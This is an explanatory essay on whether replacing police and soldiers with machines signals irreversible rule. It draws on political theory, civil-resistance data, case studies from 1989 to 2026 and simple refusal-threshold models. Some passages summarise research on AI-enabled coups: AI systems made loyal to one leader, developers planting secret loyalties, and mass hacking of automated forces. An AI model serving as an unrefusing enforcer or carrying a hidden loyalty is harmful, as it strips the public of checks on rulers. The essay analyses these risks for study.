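# Automation of enforcement roles as a warning sign of irreversible rule

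## Why rulers depend on people who can refuse orders

Automation of enforcement roles means using machines to do the jobs through which a state coerces people, such as those of riot police, border guards, palace guards, prison officers and missile officers. Governments have ordinary reasons to automate this work, including cutting costs and protecting their officers. But some researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) see a danger in it. People in these jobs can refuse an order. If machines can't, a ruler who has replaced the people may be very hard to remove, and the replacement would be an early warning of irreversible rule.

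How good a warning it is depends first on the argument behind it, which runs in five steps:

1. Coercion needs many hands. No ruler can arrest, guard or shoot more than a few people himself.
2. Those hands can refuse.
3. Rulers fear refusal, and the fear limits what they order.
4. Machines do not refuse in this way.
5. So a ruler who replaces the hands with machines removes a limit on his own power.

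Steps 1 to 4 are premises. Step 5 follows from them if using machines adds no new limit, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

Members of the security forces can refuse orders by defecting or by shirking. Defection is refusing to carry out orders, and includes going over to the opposition. Shirking is pretending to obey while doing less than ordered, for example by shooting wide or arriving late. It is usually safer than defection because it is easier to excuse, since an officer who arrives late can claim to have been delayed. A chokepoint is an enforcement role whose holders could stop a ruler's order by refusing it. For example, the riot police facing a crowd are a chokepoint for an order to clear the square, because the order can't be carried out without them.

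Premise 3 is the hardest to observe. A ruler who expects his troops to balk does not give the order, so there is no refusal to record. Instead, he pays the troops on time or concedes something to the crowd. Open refusals that bring a ruler down are only the visible cases, so a long stretch without mutinies doesn't show that the limit is weak.

Rule is irreversible when the ruled have no way left to remove or constrain their rulers. Step 5 falls well short of that, because it involves the loss of only one limit. Elections, courts, strikes, rivals within the regime and foreign pressure can also constrain a ruler, and a state could in principle automate much of its police force while all of these still worked. Only recent versions of the argument try to show that the other limits would be lost too.

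### From voluntary servitude to robot soldiers

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he probably wrote in 1552–53 and which was first printed in 1576, the French jurist Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant. He accepted that a nation that loses a war may have to serve a clique, as Athens served the Thirty Tyrants, because "we ourselves cannot always be the stronger". But he argued that an ordinary tyrant stays in power because his subjects serve him, and falls when they withdraw their support, without any need for violence. He found the foundation of tyranny in networks of people with an interest in keeping it. So a tyrant depends on the mass of his subjects to work, pay and keep quiet, and on a smaller group to make them do so.

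The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have only opinion to support them, even in the most despotic and military states. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, against their inclination, but he had to lead his mamelukes (the slave soldiers of Egypt) or his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion". On Hume's account, a despot can rule without the consent of almost everybody else, but he still needs the consent of his soldiers.

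The mamelukes are a good test of whether rulers depend on people who can refuse orders. Egypt's sultans bought them abroad as boys. This cut them off from the people of the country and should have made them about as obedient as soldiers can be, but in 1250 they killed a sultan and took the throne.

In *On Violence* (1970), the German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished power, which comes from people acting together, from violence, which relies on implements. She argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone, and that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She remarked in passing that only robot soldiers could change this, because one person at the controls could then kill at will without anyone else's agreement. She did not explain how such soldiers would work or who would build them.

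### The argument since 2025

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Like Hume, they start from the point that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. They claim that sufficiently advanced AI would make it feasible to replace all of these people with systems loyal to one person.

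Replacing soldiers with robots that obey one commander would make coups easier, because the robots would not need to be persuaded. Today the leader of a coup must win over soldiers, each of whom has to believe that enough others will join. In mature democracies this rarely works, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and, just as important, expect other soldiers to do the same. The robots would not have to make up the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest from intervening.

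Forethought also argues that without this limit, a dictator might hold power indefinitely. A dictator who seizes power with human help owes something to the people who helped him, and they can turn on him. One with a loyal AI workforce could replace even his closest allies, weaken strikes by having AI systems do the strikers' jobs, and leave systems running that pursue his goals far into the future.

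All of this assumes AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025, able to outperform top human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design and to run robots that fully replace soldiers. The three authors don't think such systems would be loyal to a leader by default, since there would be pressure to make them follow the law, but they worry about how that pressure might fail. A head of state is often formally commander-in-chief and has a reasonable claim to obedience, correct behaviour in a constitutional crisis is hard to specify, and war leaves less time for scrutiny. In one of their scenarios, engineers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. These invented cases don't establish how likely such failures are, but they clarify premise 4 by illustrating that whether a machine refuses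 an order depends on what its makers built it to refuse.

Forethought's argument assumes that someone wants to seize power, or at least to hold on to it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without that assumption. It argues that relying on human security forces keeps a state attentive to its people in two ways. First, a government cannot antagonise its forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits them, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Second, a unit or one of its members can refuse an order. Automation weakens both constraints. The paper adds that AI surveillance might let a state predict unrest and suppress it before it could put pressure on the government.

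They expect states to replace officials with AI for mostly mundane reasons. Rival states compete, software costs less than officials in the long run, and AI systems, if their owners control them successfully, do not take bribes, build private power bases or object on grounds of conscience. This makes automation harder to read as a warning sign, because a reformer who wants to remove corrupt border guards and a tyrant who wants to remove conscientious ones may buy the same system.

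Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible", but their argument depends on the economy and culture changing along with the state. The closest they come to historical evidence is that states living on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to them. No comparable record exists for enforcement, because every state so far has needed human enforcers. Kulveit and colleagues concede that it is hard to recognise how important this kind of dependence is when nobody has seen a state without it.

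### From the camera to the unsupervised machine

How far premise 4 applies to a given machine depends on what a person still has to do. It applies least to cameras, because an officer still does everything after the software finds a face. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (Feldstein 2019) recounts that in 2018 a Malaysian security force announced a partnership with the Chinese company Yitu to compare faces from officers' body cameras with a central database, and Singapore planned a pilot project that would eventually put facial recognition on every public lamppost.

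A remote-controlled system is a machine whose movements or use of force a person commands from a distance. One example is the American MQ-9 Reaper drone, whose crew flies it and fires its weapons from the ground. The crew are safer than soldiers at the scene and farther from the people they aim at, but they can still refuse orders as soldiers can, and the weapons don't fire unless an operator acts.

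In an AI-directed system, software chooses targets or actions, with people supervising or absent. The Phalanx gun on American warships is a supervised example. In its automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles while the crew watch and can stop it. Unlike a remote-controlled machine, which fires only when its operator acts, an AI-directed one keeps firing if its supervisor does nothing. A supervisor who wants to refuse therefore can't rely on shirking, the safest kind of refusal, and must intervene openly and quickly.

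Israel's Harpy drone searches an area for radar signals after launch and dives on the source, with no supervisor who could stop it. A refusal has to come before launch, from the crew or from somebody further back, such as an engineer. The Harpy attacks radars and the Phalanx shoots at missiles, both of which are much easier for a machine to recognise than a rioter among bystanders. Neither weapon was built to police a population, so they illustrate degrees of human control and are not evidence that any state has automated its riot police.

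Surveillance sits at the bottom of the scale because identifying a man does not arrest him. Someone still has to go to his flat, take him away, and stand in the road when his friends come out. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that the cameras were failing to quash the disobedience even before the uprising of January 2026, and that they did not keep millions of people off the streets in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. It still needed people to do the killing, and its use of foreigners may be the sultans' old remedy again.

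Camera surveillance also creates work for people. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine software that is 99 per cent accurate scanning a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 other people, a thousand false alarms for each true one. If the state wants a person to check each alert, a backlog builds.

Still, surveillance does weaken premise 1. The same two authors grant that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects. If this lets the police send four officers to an organiser's door the night before a march, instead of four hundred to the march itself, the ruler can pick the four he trusts most, and they never have to face a crowd that includes their relatives. He still depends on people who can refuse, but on fewer of them, and he has less reason to fear that they will.

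### The case that AI weakens autocrats

Anastasopoulos and Lian question whether rulers gain from any of this, because a system that scores people for risk needs a threshold. If officials set it low, they catch innocent people and make enemies, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents. The pair's main example is China's pandemic health codes, which sorted people into green, yellow and red. The codes confined people without clear explanation, and in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anger grew, protests broke out in several cities that November, and in December the government abruptly loosened the rules.

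The second danger on the list is false confidence. Local officials adjust figures to please their superiors, citizens feign loyalty, and the ruler mistakes the resulting data for the truth.

They think better models cannot fix this because real opponents are too rare. That seems too strong, because a system that wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms in their example, as many as there are real threats. Their other reason is more convincing. People who know what the software looks for stop doing it, so last year's data become misleading.

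If machines bring a new limit in the form of bad information, that would undermine the proviso in step 5 but leave premises 1 to 4 intact. But this limit seems to matter mainly while people do the enforcing. False alarms waste officers' time, which would be less of a problem with automated enforcement. They also anger the public, which is most dangerous to a ruler when his own forces might come to share that anger. A regime with machines to send could act on all 10,000 alerts and live with the anger. It would be badly informed, and perhaps cruel at random, but no easier to remove.

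In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) disputes premise 4 itself. He argues that authoritarian states govern by threat and by loyalty, and that neither works on autonomous AI. The police can't jail a program or frighten it into a confession, and it can relocate or multiply faster than they can follow. It can only simulate devotion to the nation or the Party, so "machine loyalty" isn't loyalty in human terms. He expects AI to make such states less secure in the longer term, as systems develop in ways that no one can predict or align.

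A weapon's lack of loyalty matters little to a ruler at the lower end of the scale, where a person decides each use of force, as with a rifle. It becomes a problem at the top, where software makes the decisions and may make ones the ruler didn't want. Veitch argues this conceptually and gives no case of a regime whose machines turned against it, but Forethought names two ways it might happen. A developer could build in a secret loyalty, or someone with superior hacking skills could take over many systems at once.

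Even so, machines that malfunction or get hacked are a poor substitute for soldiers who can refuse orders. Human refusal limits rulers because it grows more likely as the order gets worse. Troops who will clear protesters from a road may refuse to shoot them, and a ruler who knows this gives milder orders. Software faults are no more likely when an order is cruel, and hackers strike when it suits them. Either could bring down a ruler, so Veitch may well be right that autocrats would be less safe. But a hacker who did so would then control the machines, and the population would have no more power over him than over the ruler he replaced.

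## When refusal by security forces has brought rulers down

How much a ruler gains by automating enforcement depends on how often security forces refuse orders and what happens when they do. Political scientists have tried to measure both. Rulers whose armies refuse to act against mass protests nearly always fall, but many rulers whose armies obey also fall.

### Defection and the success of campaigns

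Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compared 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to change a regime, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the result. By this measure, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones.

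They recorded defection separately, as a yes or no for each campaign, and counted it only when there was evidence of a large-scale breakdown in the carrying out of orders. They then estimated how much defection changed a campaign's odds of success, allowing for factors such as how democratic the state was and whether foreign governments helped. Where the regime cracked down violently, defection more than quadrupled the odds. Among nonviolent campaigns alone, it multiplied them by about 46. Among violent campaigns, they could not distinguish its effect from chance.

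The figure of 46 multiplies the odds of success, meaning the ratio of success to failure, rather than the probability. Suppose a campaign has one chance in ten of succeeding while the security forces stay loyal, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 46 gives odds of about 5 to 1, or a chance of roughly 84 per cent. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so the true effect could be much smaller. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without any large defection.

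Stephan and Chenoweth expected peaceful campaigns to cause more defections than violent ones, since soldiers should find it harder to shoot people who aren't shooting back, but their statistics did not support this. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think such studies grouped too many kinds of disloyalty together. When they separated the kinds, they found that peaceful campaigns made shirking, open criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and changing sides were more likely in violent campaigns. They attribute this to what a soldier stands to lose by repressing, fighting or leaving, which depends on the kind of opponent he faces.

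If this is right, automation would weaken peaceful movements especially. Much of the disloyalty they produce among security forces takes quiet forms such as shirking, and the supervisor of an AI-directed machine has no chance to shirk.

Other researchers have criticized the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) expanded their article into a book of the same title, and Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran its main models. He argues that records often miss peaceful movements that fail early but include failed armed revolts. In his simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the book's main finding. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, add that the book misreported some results, and they see no clear basis in the data for a large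 advantage for peaceful campaigns. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

This dispute matters less for the finding about defection. A mutiny tends to make the news, so in most of the unrecorded failures the security forces probably obeyed. Adding those failures would lower the success rate of peaceful campaigns but strengthen the link between defection and success. The 53 per cent is not a reliable forecast, though. Chenoweth's Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard estimates that about 90 per cent of mass movements for democracy have failed since 2010.

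### Forty endgames

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied what they call the dictator's endgame, in which a mostly peaceful mass movement demands that the ruler go, the police and other internal forces can't contain it, and the ruler needs the army to survive. They found 40 endgames between 1946 and 2014 and recorded whether the army first repressed the protests, staged a coup, or shifted its loyalty, which includes simply staying in barracks.

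| Army's first response | Endgames | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (one case too recent to tell) |

In 19 of 21 cases where the army shifted its loyalty or staged a coup, the ruler was gone within a year. The other two rulers, in Albania and Madagascar, made concessions and left after losing elections within about two years.

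Obedient armies often failed to keep rulers in power. Of the 19 rulers whose armies attacked the crowds, 12 fell within a year, most often because of pressure from inside the regime. In Poland in 1970, the army and police bloodily put down the shipyard workers, and then the Politburo pushed out the party leader, Władysław Gomułka. A ruler who automated his army and changed nothing else could still be removed by his colleagues in this way.

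Some of those twelve fell to refusals that came late. Croissant and colleagues code only the army's initial decision, so Venezuela in 1958 counts as repression, although mutinies followed and the dictator fled after losing much of the military. So does Iran in 1978, where the Shah's army fired on crowds in September but declared itself neutral the following February and let the revolution win. The table therefore understates how often refusal mattered.

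Armies repressed protesters in 9 of 12 endgames under military regimes, compared with 5 of 14 under ruling parties and 3 of 12 under personal dictators. Where rulers had chosen soldiers by ethnic group, sect, tribe or home region, 11 of 17 armies repressed, compared with 8 of 23 elsewhere. Armies with a record of atrocities were also more likely to repress (14 of 25, compared with 5 of 15 without one), presumably because their officers had more to fear from the ruler's fall. The make-up of the crowd predicted very little. Of the 19 movements that armies attacked, 15 were diverse, although many scholars expect soldiers to spare a broad movement that resembles them.

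These gaps rest on so few cases that if four of the 17 hand-picked armies had behaved differently, the effect of hand-picking would nearly disappear. Endgames are also an unusual way for a dictator to fall. Croissant and colleagues cite a count in which peaceful mass protest removed only 7 per cent of the autocrats who lost power between 1950 and 2012, while coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third.

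### Refusal as cause and as consequence

Some soldiers defect because the regime is already finished and they don't want to be on the losing side. In those cases, defection results from the campaign's success and explains little of it. Stephan and Chenoweth admit that their design can't separate defections that cause success from those that result from it, because they treat each campaign as a single observation and don't track the order of events within it. Both probably happen at once. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* points out that soldiers who defect because they expect a movement to win also help it to win.

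The datasets also miss every refusal that a ruler prevented by making concessions, because they record such a campaign as a success without defection. Some of the peaceful campaigns that won while the security forces stayed loyal may be cases of this kind, but nobody can say how many.

Researchers also disagree about which cases count as loyalty shifts. Croissant and colleagues include East Germany in 1989 because its army stayed in barracks, whereas Stephan and Chenoweth write that many of that year's revolutions succeeded without defections by the security forces. Croissant's team classifies the Egyptian army's actions in 2011 as a coup, while others treat them as a model case of soldiers siding with protesters. The newest dataset, which Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2026) describe in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013*, ends before any state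 could have replaced a police force with AI-directed machines, so none of this work measures the effects of doing so.

### Specialised forces and rival forces

The nearest evidence comes from how rulers organise their human forces. Many states divide their security forces into several organisations, and *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) argues that the effect of doing so depends on the reason. A ruler who fears a coup sets up rival forces to check one another. He often keeps them badly trained and discourages joint exercises, so that they can't combine against him. Their soldiers resent this and doubt they could beat an uprising. A government with little fear of a coup may divide its forces so that each can specialise, as India does with heavy units for a war with Pakistan and lighter ones for insurgencies.

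Dworschak tested the idea on 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006, with one observation for each year of each campaign, or 928 in all. His index of specialisation is twice the square root of the number of ground forces, plus the sum of the squares of their shares of personnel. A state with a single force scores 3. The score rises with the number of forces. It also rises as their sizes become more unequal, because a small force beside a large one is more likely to be a specialist than a rival. He can't observe a government's motives, so he infers them from its risk of a coup.

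Where that risk was very low, the predicted chance of defection fell from 76 per cent at a score of 3 to 14 per cent at a score of 5, which is about the score of a state with five forces, the largest of which has 70 per cent of the personnel. Where the risk was high, dividing the forces seemed to make defection more likely, though this is less certain. The evidence that defection became less likely at low risk is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the drop. Defections occurred in only 22 per cent of the observations that had a record, so 76 per cent describes an extreme case. More than a third of observations had no record either way, and the model had to estimate them, though the result held when he left those out.

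In Dworschak's account, soldiers stay with a government they expect to win, and a force with the right training and equipment expects to win. Giving drones and robots to a specialised riot force should therefore reduce refusal, because fewer people have to obey and those who remain are more confident of winning. Refusal could become rarer well before machines had replaced most of the people.

Automation might make defection more likely if a ruler gave the machines to a favoured guard to keep the army in check. Tunisia's dictator Ben Ali kept his army small and underfunded, and in 2011 the units least able to face large crowds were the ones that defected. The risk therefore depends partly on which force receives the machines and whether other forces lose money to pay for them.

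### Four refusals

On Monday 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. The authorities had assembled thousands of men, including riot police, secret police and factory militias, with soldiers in reserve. The militias were part-time units of workers who would have had to face their own neighbours, and some members stayed away. But the decisive refusal came from officials above them. Three local party secretaries, the conductor Kurt Masur and two others issued an appeal for calm, which was broadcast over loudspeakers in the streets. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party chief, telephoned Berlin for instructions but got no decision in time. Faced with a crowd far larger than anyone had planned for, he and the police chief let it pass and told their men to act only in self-defence. Nine days later the party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, and within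 a month the Berlin border was open.

No explicit order to fire that night has come to light, so nobody is known to have refused one. But the officials on the spot declined to start a battle that their superiors wanted them to be ready for. *The Dictator's Endgame*, a project by Croissant's team at the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA), attributes the army's behaviour to interest more than conscience. Honecker could no longer convince its leaders that he would reward loyalty or punish disloyalty.

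In Moscow in 1991, refusal by security forces brought down men who were trying to seize power. On 18 August a committee that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and cut off his communications, including those for nuclear weapons. The next day it announced that it had taken power. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, held out in the Russian parliament building with thousands of people around it. The committee planned to storm the building in the early hours of 21 August, with paratroopers and interior ministry troops clearing a path through the crowd and Alpha, the KGB's counter-terrorist unit, breaking in.

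Alpha's officers thought they could take the building, but only with heavy loss of life, and they refused. The deputy interior minister, Boris Gromov, held back his troops, and Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, stalled while keeping in touch with Yeltsin's side. The assault never came, and in the morning the defence minister ordered the army out of the city.

Most of the evidence comes from officers who gave their accounts after the plot had failed, when having refused reflected well on them. Some accounts suggest that the final order never went out. Still, the case fits poorly with the view that soldiers refuse mainly because they expect to lose. Alpha was a highly specialised unit and was confident it would win the fight, although its officers may have doubted that the committee would last.

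In July 2024, police and paramilitary forces in Bangladesh fired on students protesting against quotas for government jobs, and the government imposed a curfew and sent in the army. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died in three weeks, most of them shot by security forces. On the night of 4 August, the army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, and his generals decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew, two serving officers told Reuters. The next day huge crowds walked into Dhaka past the troops, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India. The police had not defected, and some were still shooting that day, but they could not hold the capital without the army.

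In Madagascar in 2025, the decisive refusal came from a unit that had no part in controlling crowds. Young people had been protesting since late September about cuts to water and electricity, and gendarmes and police had fired tear gas and bullets at them. On 11 October soldiers of CAPSAT, an army corps responsible for personnel and administration, announced that they would not obey orders to shoot, urged others to do the same, and escorted the protesters into the capital's central square. President Andry Rajoelina left the country within days. A CAPSAT colonel then took power, which fits the poor record of coups in Croissant's table.

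### Iran, where the forces obeyed

No large unit is known to have refused orders during Iran's uprising of January 2026. The forces that did the shooting were mainly the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij (a volunteer militia under the Guards' command), the police, and the foreign Shia militias that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. Some members of the security forces may have quietly shirked, but an internet shutdown made this hard to see from outside Iran.

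The clerics who founded the Guards in 1979 had just watched the Shah's army give up, and they did not want to depend on it. In Croissant's data, armies defended only 12 of the 28 rulers who had a rival force of this kind. But Iran's Guards are more than a check on the army. They have a large share of the economy, they recruit for ideological commitment, and a new government could hold them responsible for killing protesters in several earlier crackdowns. Those crackdowns had also given them practice in this kind of repression.

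Iran's rulers kept their security forces obedient without replacing anyone with machines, so the absence of such machines is not reassuring in a state with similar forces. A ruler with such forces also gains less from automation than one who relies on conscripts from every part of the country, so the same purchase of armed robots would be a bigger and more worrying change in the state that relies on conscripts.

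### Which units decided

In all four successful cases, commanders some way behind the front line decided the outcome. They led forces that the ruler was holding in reserve or counting on for the final effort, and most made up their minds hours before their men would have had to shoot. The riot police facing the crowd rarely decided the outcome by themselves. Four famous cases can't show how common this pattern is, since refusals close to the crowd may have attracted less attention. But it is consistent with Croissant's finding that the army's choice matters most once the police have failed.

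Croissant and colleagues note that generals may hold back because they fear discipline will collapse if they order troops to fire on a peaceful crowd. A general commanding machines would have less reason to fear this. He could still refuse, but he would lose the excuse that his men would not obey, and the ruler would have more reason to replace him with someone willing.

*A long walk to freedom?* (Williamson, 2018), a study of 250 campaigns between 1945 and 2006, found that defections become less likely the longer a peaceful campaign lasts. The crisis in Moscow took three days, the one in Madagascar less than three weeks, and the one in Bangladesh about five weeks. A ruler may therefore need reliable enforcers for only a few weeks, which is a much smaller requirement than a permanent replacement for his army.

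Automation is more likely to free a ruler from dependence on the army by strengthening the police than by replacing soldiers, so an observer who looks only for robot soldiers could miss it. Armies get the chance to refuse when the police fail and the ruler has to call for help. If machines allowed the police to hold the streets, he would never need to ask, and even an entirely human army would not limit him. Had the police in Dhaka been able to close the roads into the city on 5 August, the generals' decision not to fire might have done Hasina little harm.

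## Which roles to watch and how many machines make refusal ineffective

The number of machines a ruler needs to make refusal ineffective depends on how many refusals it takes to block an order. In a mass role, such as riot policing, many people share the work, and refusal succeeds only if enough of them take part. In a veto role, such as launching nuclear missiles, an order passes through a few people in turn, and any one of them can stop it. A simple calculation for each kind of role illustrates the difference, using made-up numbers that do not come from the research literature.

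### Mass roles

Let H be the strength of the human force, counted in officers, and M the strength of its machines, counted as the number of officers whose work they can do. K is the holding capacity, the least strength the regime needs to put down a given challenge. If a share f of the officers refuse, the strength left is H × (1 − f) + M. The regime falls when this drops below K, which happens when

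f > (H + M − K) / H

Suppose a police force has 10,000 officers and needs 6,000 to hold the capital against a large uprising. Without machines, the regime falls if more than 40 per cent of the officers refuse. The ruler can use machines to replace officers or to reinforce them.

| Machine strength (M) | Officers left if machines replace them | Share who must refuse | Share who must refuse if all 10,000 officers stay |
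|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 50% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 67% | 80% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | no refusal is enough | no refusal is enough |

If machines replace 4,000 of the 10,000 officers, it still takes just over 4,000 refusals to bring the regime down, but they have to come from the remaining 6,000 officers. Adding the machines to the full force instead costs more and raises the number of refusals needed to 8,000.

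Once M reaches K, the regime survives even if every officer refuses. If machines replace officers one for one, this happens while 4,000 officers are still at work, so an observer who waits for the police to disappear will be far too late. If no more than half of the officers would ever refuse, the ruler is safe even earlier, after replacing 2,000 of them, a fifth of the force.

The danger point also depends on the size of the challenge. If 3,000 officers can contain a student march, 3,000 machines are enough to make refusal ineffective there, though not in a national uprising. AI might also make K larger, since Veitch expects it to leave authoritarian states with more redundant and disaffected citizens.

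The formula treats people and machines as interchangeable, which may be wrong. *Civil Dissent and Repression* (Koren and Mukherjee, 2021) argues that regular police and militias complement each other, and machines might need people in the same way. Suppose making arrests and searching buildings always takes at least 2,000 officers. Replacing 4,000 officers would still raise the threshold to 67 per cent, but replacing 6,000 would leave 4,000 officers, and the regime would fall if more than half of them refused. If the ruler replaced 8,000, he would need every one of the remaining 2,000. So a machine that takes over the last task requiring a person may matter more than thousands of machines that do easier tasks.

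Official figures for H and M can also be far too high. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024) models a ruler who gives his security chief a budget and can't see how much of it the chief steals. In the model, even a chief who would lose everything if the ruler fell spends no more than half of the budget on security, because he wants something left to protect. More corruption can therefore go with higher spending and weaker forces. The paper's example is the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, the largest in the world relative to population. On 8 October 1989, the day before the march in Leipzig, its minister ordered mass arrests, and the local offices ignored him. A corrupt force can also steal from a budget for robots, so the number of machines a state has bought is at best an upper limit on M.

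### Veto roles

If each person in a chain independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, and one refusal is enough to stop it, a chain of n people stops the order with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That probability is 67 per cent for five people, 36 per cent for two, and 20 per cent for one.

Automating one of five posts lowers the chance of a refusal by about 8 percentage points, and automating the last remaining post lowers it by 20. A state could automate all five by changing a control system, which would affect a handful of jobs.

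In a mass role, the same 20 per cent chance of refusal would not stop the ruler. If 10,000 officers each decided independently, about 2,000 would refuse, and almost never more than 2,200, so a ruler who needed 6,000 would have enough. Mass refusal works only when officers influence one another or react to the same events.

In a chain, shared reactions make refusal less effective. Suppose that in half of all crises everybody believes the order is justified and nobody refuses, while in the other half each person has a 40 per cent chance of refusing. Each person's average chance of refusing is still 20 per cent, but five people now stop the order only 46 per cent of the time. A ruler who picks all five for their obedience can lower that figure much further.

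A leader may also be able to get around a refusal. In October 1973 the American attorney general and his deputy both refused to dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon and left office, and the next official in line dismissed him the same evening. A role carries a real veto only if the order has to go through particular people, for example because they hold the keys.

### When refusals spread, officers change sides or machines fail

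Refusals can spread from one unit to another because officers don't want to be alone in obeying a ruler who is about to fall or in refusing one who survives. Dragu and Lupu (2018) argue in *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* that repression becomes this kind of coordination problem when dissent has grown powerful, so officers who expect others to disobey will disobey too.

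Tyson and Smith (2018), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, put the ruler's supporters and his opponents into one model. The regime survives if

w + λE > R

where R is the share of opponents who rebel, E the share of supporters who stand by the regime, λ the strength of the supporters relative to the opponents, and w the strength the regime has whatever its supporters do. Nobody knows exactly how strong the regime is, so everyone has to guess what others will do. If supporters expect it to fall, they desert, and this makes it weak. When supporters matter enough, the same facts can lead to either of two outcomes, one in which they rally and opponents stay at home and one in which they desert and opponents rebel.

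Replacing supporters with machines moves strength from λE to w, which beliefs can't reduce. This makes sudden collapses less likely. It also discourages opponents, because in the model they rebel less when they expect the regime to be strong. In the illustration, machines make refusal harder in two ways: they raise the share of officers who must refuse, and they make each officer less confident that others will.

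Refusing is harder still if the ruler can react quickly. *Reaction time* (2025) models a group whose members gain from defying someone with power over them only if enough of them do so. If that person can react quickly and the number needed is high enough, nobody defies him, even if he can punish only a few. AI monitoring of police radios and movements might let a ruler react that quickly while his machines raise the number of refusals needed.

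Defectors who change sides make refusal more effective. If each one adds as much to the uprising as he takes from the regime, every threshold in the illustration halves, to 20 per cent with no machines and 33 per cent when machines replace 4,000 officers. The ruler then needs to replace 8,000 officers, rather than 6,000, before refusal can no longer bring him down. But Dahl and colleagues found that peaceful movements tend to produce quieter kinds of disloyalty, so the original thresholds probably fit such movements better.

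Machine failures can leave a ruler worse off than if he had bought no machines. If machines have replaced 4,000 officers and half the machines fail, the regime falls when more than 33 per cent of the remaining officers refuse, compared with 40 per cent before the replacement. In the illustration, replacement makes the regime easier to bring down whenever fewer than 60 per cent of the machines work. If they all fail at once, the 6,000 remaining officers are only just enough, and a few refusals would bring down the regime. Machines added to a full force don't carry this risk, unless someone turns them against the ruler.

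Failures of this kind, like the hacking that Forethought describes, are likely to affect many machines at once, since the machines may share the same software. A careful ruler would therefore keep more officers than the formula suggests, at least until he trusted the machines. A state that cuts officers while it buys machines either trusts the machines or is being careless.

### What the ruler does with his new strength

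In Tyson and Smith's model, a ruler does best by rewarding his supporters if they matter a great deal, and by punishing opponents if his supporters matter little. Automation would push him towards punishing opponents. *The Punisher's Dilemma* (de Mesquita, Myatt and colleagues, 2023) finds that a government is less willing to repress large movements when repression costs it more, which can encourage people to join them. If machines make repression cheaper, fewer people might protest, and K would rarely be tested.

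A ruler's behaviour could also change abruptly. In the model from *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019), rulers who can repress all political activity do so, while those with more moderate capacity may allow open opposition. A government could therefore tolerate its critics for years while gradually adding machines, then silence them once it had enough machines to do so completely.

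*Repressive agent defections* presents a model in which leaders have a reason to repress in order to look secure to their own forces and so deter them from defecting. A ruler with machines has less need to look secure to anyone, so he might be less violent rather than more. But this seems a small comfort, since he would also have less to fear from using violence.

### Who commands the machines

Whether machines protect a ruler from his own generals depends on who controls them. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, modelled a ruler who chooses a general and decides how many resources to give him. If the general attempts a coup, he must defeat the ruler's guard and then whatever threat the state faces from outside the government, such as an invasion or an uprising. A large threat keeps him loyal, because there is little point in seizing a state that is about to fall.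 He stays loyal if the threat T satisfies

T ≥ (s / c) × [s / (s + 1) − (b + c)]

Here s is the strength of his forces (their resources multiplied by his competence), c is what a coup costs him and b is what he gains from the existing regime. The ruler's guard has a strength of 1, and the benefit of ruling is also 1.

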